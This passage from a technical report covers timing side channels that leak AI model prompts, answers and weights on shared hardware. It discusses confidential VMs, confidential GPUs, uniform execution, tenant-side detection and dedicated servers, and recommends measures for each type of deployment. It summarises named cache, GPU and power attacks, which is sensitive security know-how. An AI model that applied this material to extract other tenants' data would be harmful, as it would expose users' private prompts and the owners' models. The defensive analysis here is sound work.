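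Both technologies encrypt main memory, but this does not hide timing. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) explains that the encryption engine sits between the processor chip and the memory, so data in the caches is unencrypted. Encrypting the caches too would not help, because a timing attacker never reads the victim's data. Looking up a token loads a particular line into the cache, and the attacker learns which one.

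Memory encryption can even create a new channel. A processor may hold two cached copies of the same memory, one decrypted for the virtual machine and one encrypted for the host. AMD's processors keep them consistent by removing one copy when a program accesses the other. Giner, Neela and Gruss exploited this behavior in an attack called Cohere+Reload. Intel acknowledges that its own safeguard against conflicting copies can give an attacker a more precise side channel, down to a single cache line.

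The companies acknowledge these limits. AMD's (2020) threat table for SEV-SNP, which Rust Digger reproduces, lists no protection against Prime+Probe, memory page tracking or fingerprinting through performance counters. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who showed that a malicious host could infer data from a TDX machine. It describes observation of shared caches as "architecturally permitted" and says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak. Google excluded leaks of memory access patterns from its security review of TDX 1.5.

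Intel and AMD both recommend software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. But a major attraction of TDX and SEV-SNP is that customers can run their existing software unchanged, and when that software runs models, its memory accesses usually do depend on the input. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, counts side channels as part of the surface a hostile host can attack, which is a more realistic view of what a customer has to defend.

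Confidential computing gives some protection against other tenants. TDX returns a fixed pattern when the hypervisor tries to read a protected virtual machine's memory, even during transient execution. A tenant who tricked the hypervisor into loading that memory, as in L1TF Reloaded, should therefore get nothing useful. AMD's restrictions on cached memory also block Flush+Reload from outside the virtual machine. HyperTheft copied models by watching for repeated ciphertext, which required the host to read that ciphertext. According to AMD's *SNPeek*, Zen 5 processors can now hide it.

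Other timing differences remain visible. Kalyanapu and colleagues could still see the matrix unit's waking delay when the unit ran inside an SGX enclave.

### Confidential GPUs

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend a confidential virtual machine to the GPU and encrypt data travelling between the GPU and the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, basic physical attacks and replayed data among the threats this covers. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Neither list mentions timing, and the part on side channels deals only with management access and performance counters.

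Disabling the counters would stop one of MoEcho's two GPU attacks, but not the other, which used the GPU's cache of address translations. A more important protection is that each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine, so no other tenant can time the victim's turns or kernel launches from inside it. A customer can get the same protection without encryption by renting a whole GPU.

When a Hopper server uses several GPUs for confidential computing, all eight of its GPUs go to one virtual machine, and data travels between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but encryption does not hide how busy a link is, which NVBleed measured on older GPUs.

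Outsiders have limited means to check the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's public information is fragmented and that the GPU's kernel module is the only open-source part of the system. The researchers had to infer how some other parts work, and they reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA.

### Making every input look the same

Uniform execution extends constant-time programming from encryption software to models, so that the program behaves the same way for every input. The program must not use a secret to choose its next instruction or a memory address, and it must avoid instructions that take longer for some values.

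A mixture-of-experts model breaks these rules by design. If each token normally uses two of 16 equal experts, running all 16 to hide the choice takes eight times as much expert computation. The whole model slows down less, because it also does work that every token needs. If the experts normally take up a share f of the running time, the new running time is

(1 − f) + 8f = 1 + 7f

times the old one. With f at 60 per cent, the model takes 5.2 times as long and needs about five times as many machines to serve the same customers.

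The extra memory traffic depends on how many requests the service processes together. If each of B tokens picks two of the 16 experts at random, the share of experts that the machine has to read anyway is

1 − (14/16)^B.

The expected share of experts used is 12.5 per cent for one token, 88 per cent for 16 tokens and nearly 99 per cent for 32. A busy service therefore already reads almost all the experts, but running every expert on every token would still multiply the calculations by eight. Large batches give some protection without the extra calculations, because an attacker who sees that an expert was active cannot easily tell whose token used it. The amount of work each expert does still varies, so batching weakens the signal but does not remove it.

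Hiding the length of an answer has less overhead. Suppose answers run from 1 to 500 tokens, with every length equally likely. The exact length reveals log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. If the model keeps computing until the next multiple of 50 tokens, only ten lengths are possible and the attacker learns 3.3 bits. This adds about 25 tokens to the average answer of 250, or 10 per cent. Padding every answer to 500 tokens would hide the length completely, but it would double the average amount of computation.

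Uniform execution has to cover all the software that handles the secret. Neela and colleagues demonstrated this with M2Crypto, a Python package that passes messages to the OpenSSL encryption library. When a message was malformed, the package ran extra code to report the error. The administrator could detect that code moving into the cache, and so could decrypt a message by sending many altered versions and observing which caused errors. The developers have since fixed the package, but software that serves models has similar layers, any of which may run different code for different prompts.

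Even a perfectly uniform program processes different numbers for different inputs, so it remains open to Hertzbleed and THOR.

### What a tenant can do alone

A cloud tenant cannot partition the host's cache, so Daneshmand and colleagues built a tool that combines detection with two ways of hiding the signal.

A fast classifier flags a possible attack within about 7 milliseconds, and a slower one then checks whether it was a false alarm. If the attack is on the cache, the program loads the memory around its secrets so that the attacker sees misleading activity. Without the defence, the attacker recovered an AES key with no errors. The detector's own memory reads raised the share of wrong bits to between 32 and 37 per cent, and the extra loads raised it to between 46 and 51 per cent. An error rate of 50 per cent would leave the attacker with no information, but by the capacity formula given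 earlier, a rate of 46 per cent still leaves about 0.5 per cent of the original information. A patient attacker could therefore in theory recover the key by repeating the measurement. Daneshmand and colleagues accept this, and use the misleading activity only to gain time until the tenant can move the program elsewhere.

Against Spectre, the program encrypts the threatened data in memory and decrypts it only for its own legitimate reads. In tests of four variants, no data leaked before this protection began. The fastest variant normally read 4,420 bytes a second, at which rate it would read 31 bytes of a 32-byte key in 7 milliseconds. The absence of leaks therefore probably depends on how long the attack takes to start working.

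When nobody was attacking, encryption routines took at most about 3 per cent longer with the defence running, and the detector used up to 3.7 per cent of a processor's time and 43 megabytes of memory. Under constant attack, an RSA operation took 42 per cent longer and an AES operation nearly six times as long. A neighbour could exploit this to slow the victim down without stealing anything.

The detector's main limitation for AI is how little memory it can watch. It watched 8 kilobytes in most tests and can watch up to 512 kilobytes, enough for keys and passwords. The 1-megabyte output table in the earlier example is twice that maximum, and a model's weights are far larger. An attacker can also avoid detection by slowing down. The fast classifier began to miss Flush+Reload attacks when they were stretched to 128 times their normal duration and Spectre attacks at 32 times, though such slow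 attacks are also less likely to succeed.

The tool can therefore protect the credentials that give access to a model. To protect prompts and answers, a tenant has to change the software that runs the model, for example by batching requests or making table lookups uniform.

### What separate hardware removes

| What the tenant has alone | Channels removed | Channels left |
|---|---|---|
| A core | L1 cache, sibling thread and the matrix unit's waking delay | L3 cache, cache directory, memory and power |
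| A GPU | Turn lengths, address translations and the barrier leak between MIG instances | Links to other GPUs; caches of the CPU that handles the text |
| A server | All channels between tenants on the same machine | Remote timing; other programs that the tenant runs there |

A dedicated GPU does not protect steps that run on the CPU, such as tokenization. Other tenants on the same CPU may share its L3 cache with those steps.

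A dedicated server keeps other tenants off the hardware, but the service's customers can still time its replies. FeatureBleed and Hertzbleed need only those timings, so renting more hardware doesn't stop them. The service has to hide the timing differences itself, for instance by releasing every reply after a fixed time. The tenant also has to keep untrusted programs off the server, including code from the tenant's own users.

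The cost of separate hardware depends on how much of it would otherwise be idle:

cost multiple = use of the hardware when shared / use when dedicated.

A tenant that moves from a shared server kept 60 per cent busy to its own server kept 15 per cent busy needs four times as much hardware for the same work. A model that fits into one of a GPU's seven MIG instances needs up to seven times as much if it gets the whole GPU. But a large language model that already fills its servers needs no extra hardware. The largest models, whose weights are worth the most, therefore need the least extra hardware to isolate.

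Daneshmand and colleagues note that customers of serverless platforms such as AWS Fargate cannot choose a dedicated machine. Customers who do use AWS's dedicated machines also regain access to the processor's activity counters, which they can use to look for attacks by their own programs.

### Measures for each kind of deployment

The table applies to a fully patched host with a trustworthy administrator. The measures in the third column should close the timing channels described so far to unprivileged attackers, while those in the last column only make an attack harder. A customer who distrusts the administrator also needs confidential computing and uniform execution.

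| Deployment | Likely attacker | Sufficient measures | Partial measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent | A plug-in or another program on the same computer | Run untrusted programs on a different computer; allow no outside queries to the model | Private copy of the model file; SMT off; uniform lookup in the output table |
| Fractional GPU | A tenant who shares the GPU or its host | Move to a whole server; release replies at fixed times | A whole GPU; large batches; padded answers |
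| Rented server | A remote customer, or a user whose code runs beside the model | Run users' code on other machines; release replies at fixed times | Limits on queries; separate cores for users' code |
| Frontier model | A remote customer, or a tenant beside a supporting system | Dedicated servers for the model, its keys, the login system and the prompt filters; release replies at fixed times | Short-lived credentials; download limits; the tenant-side detector for keys |
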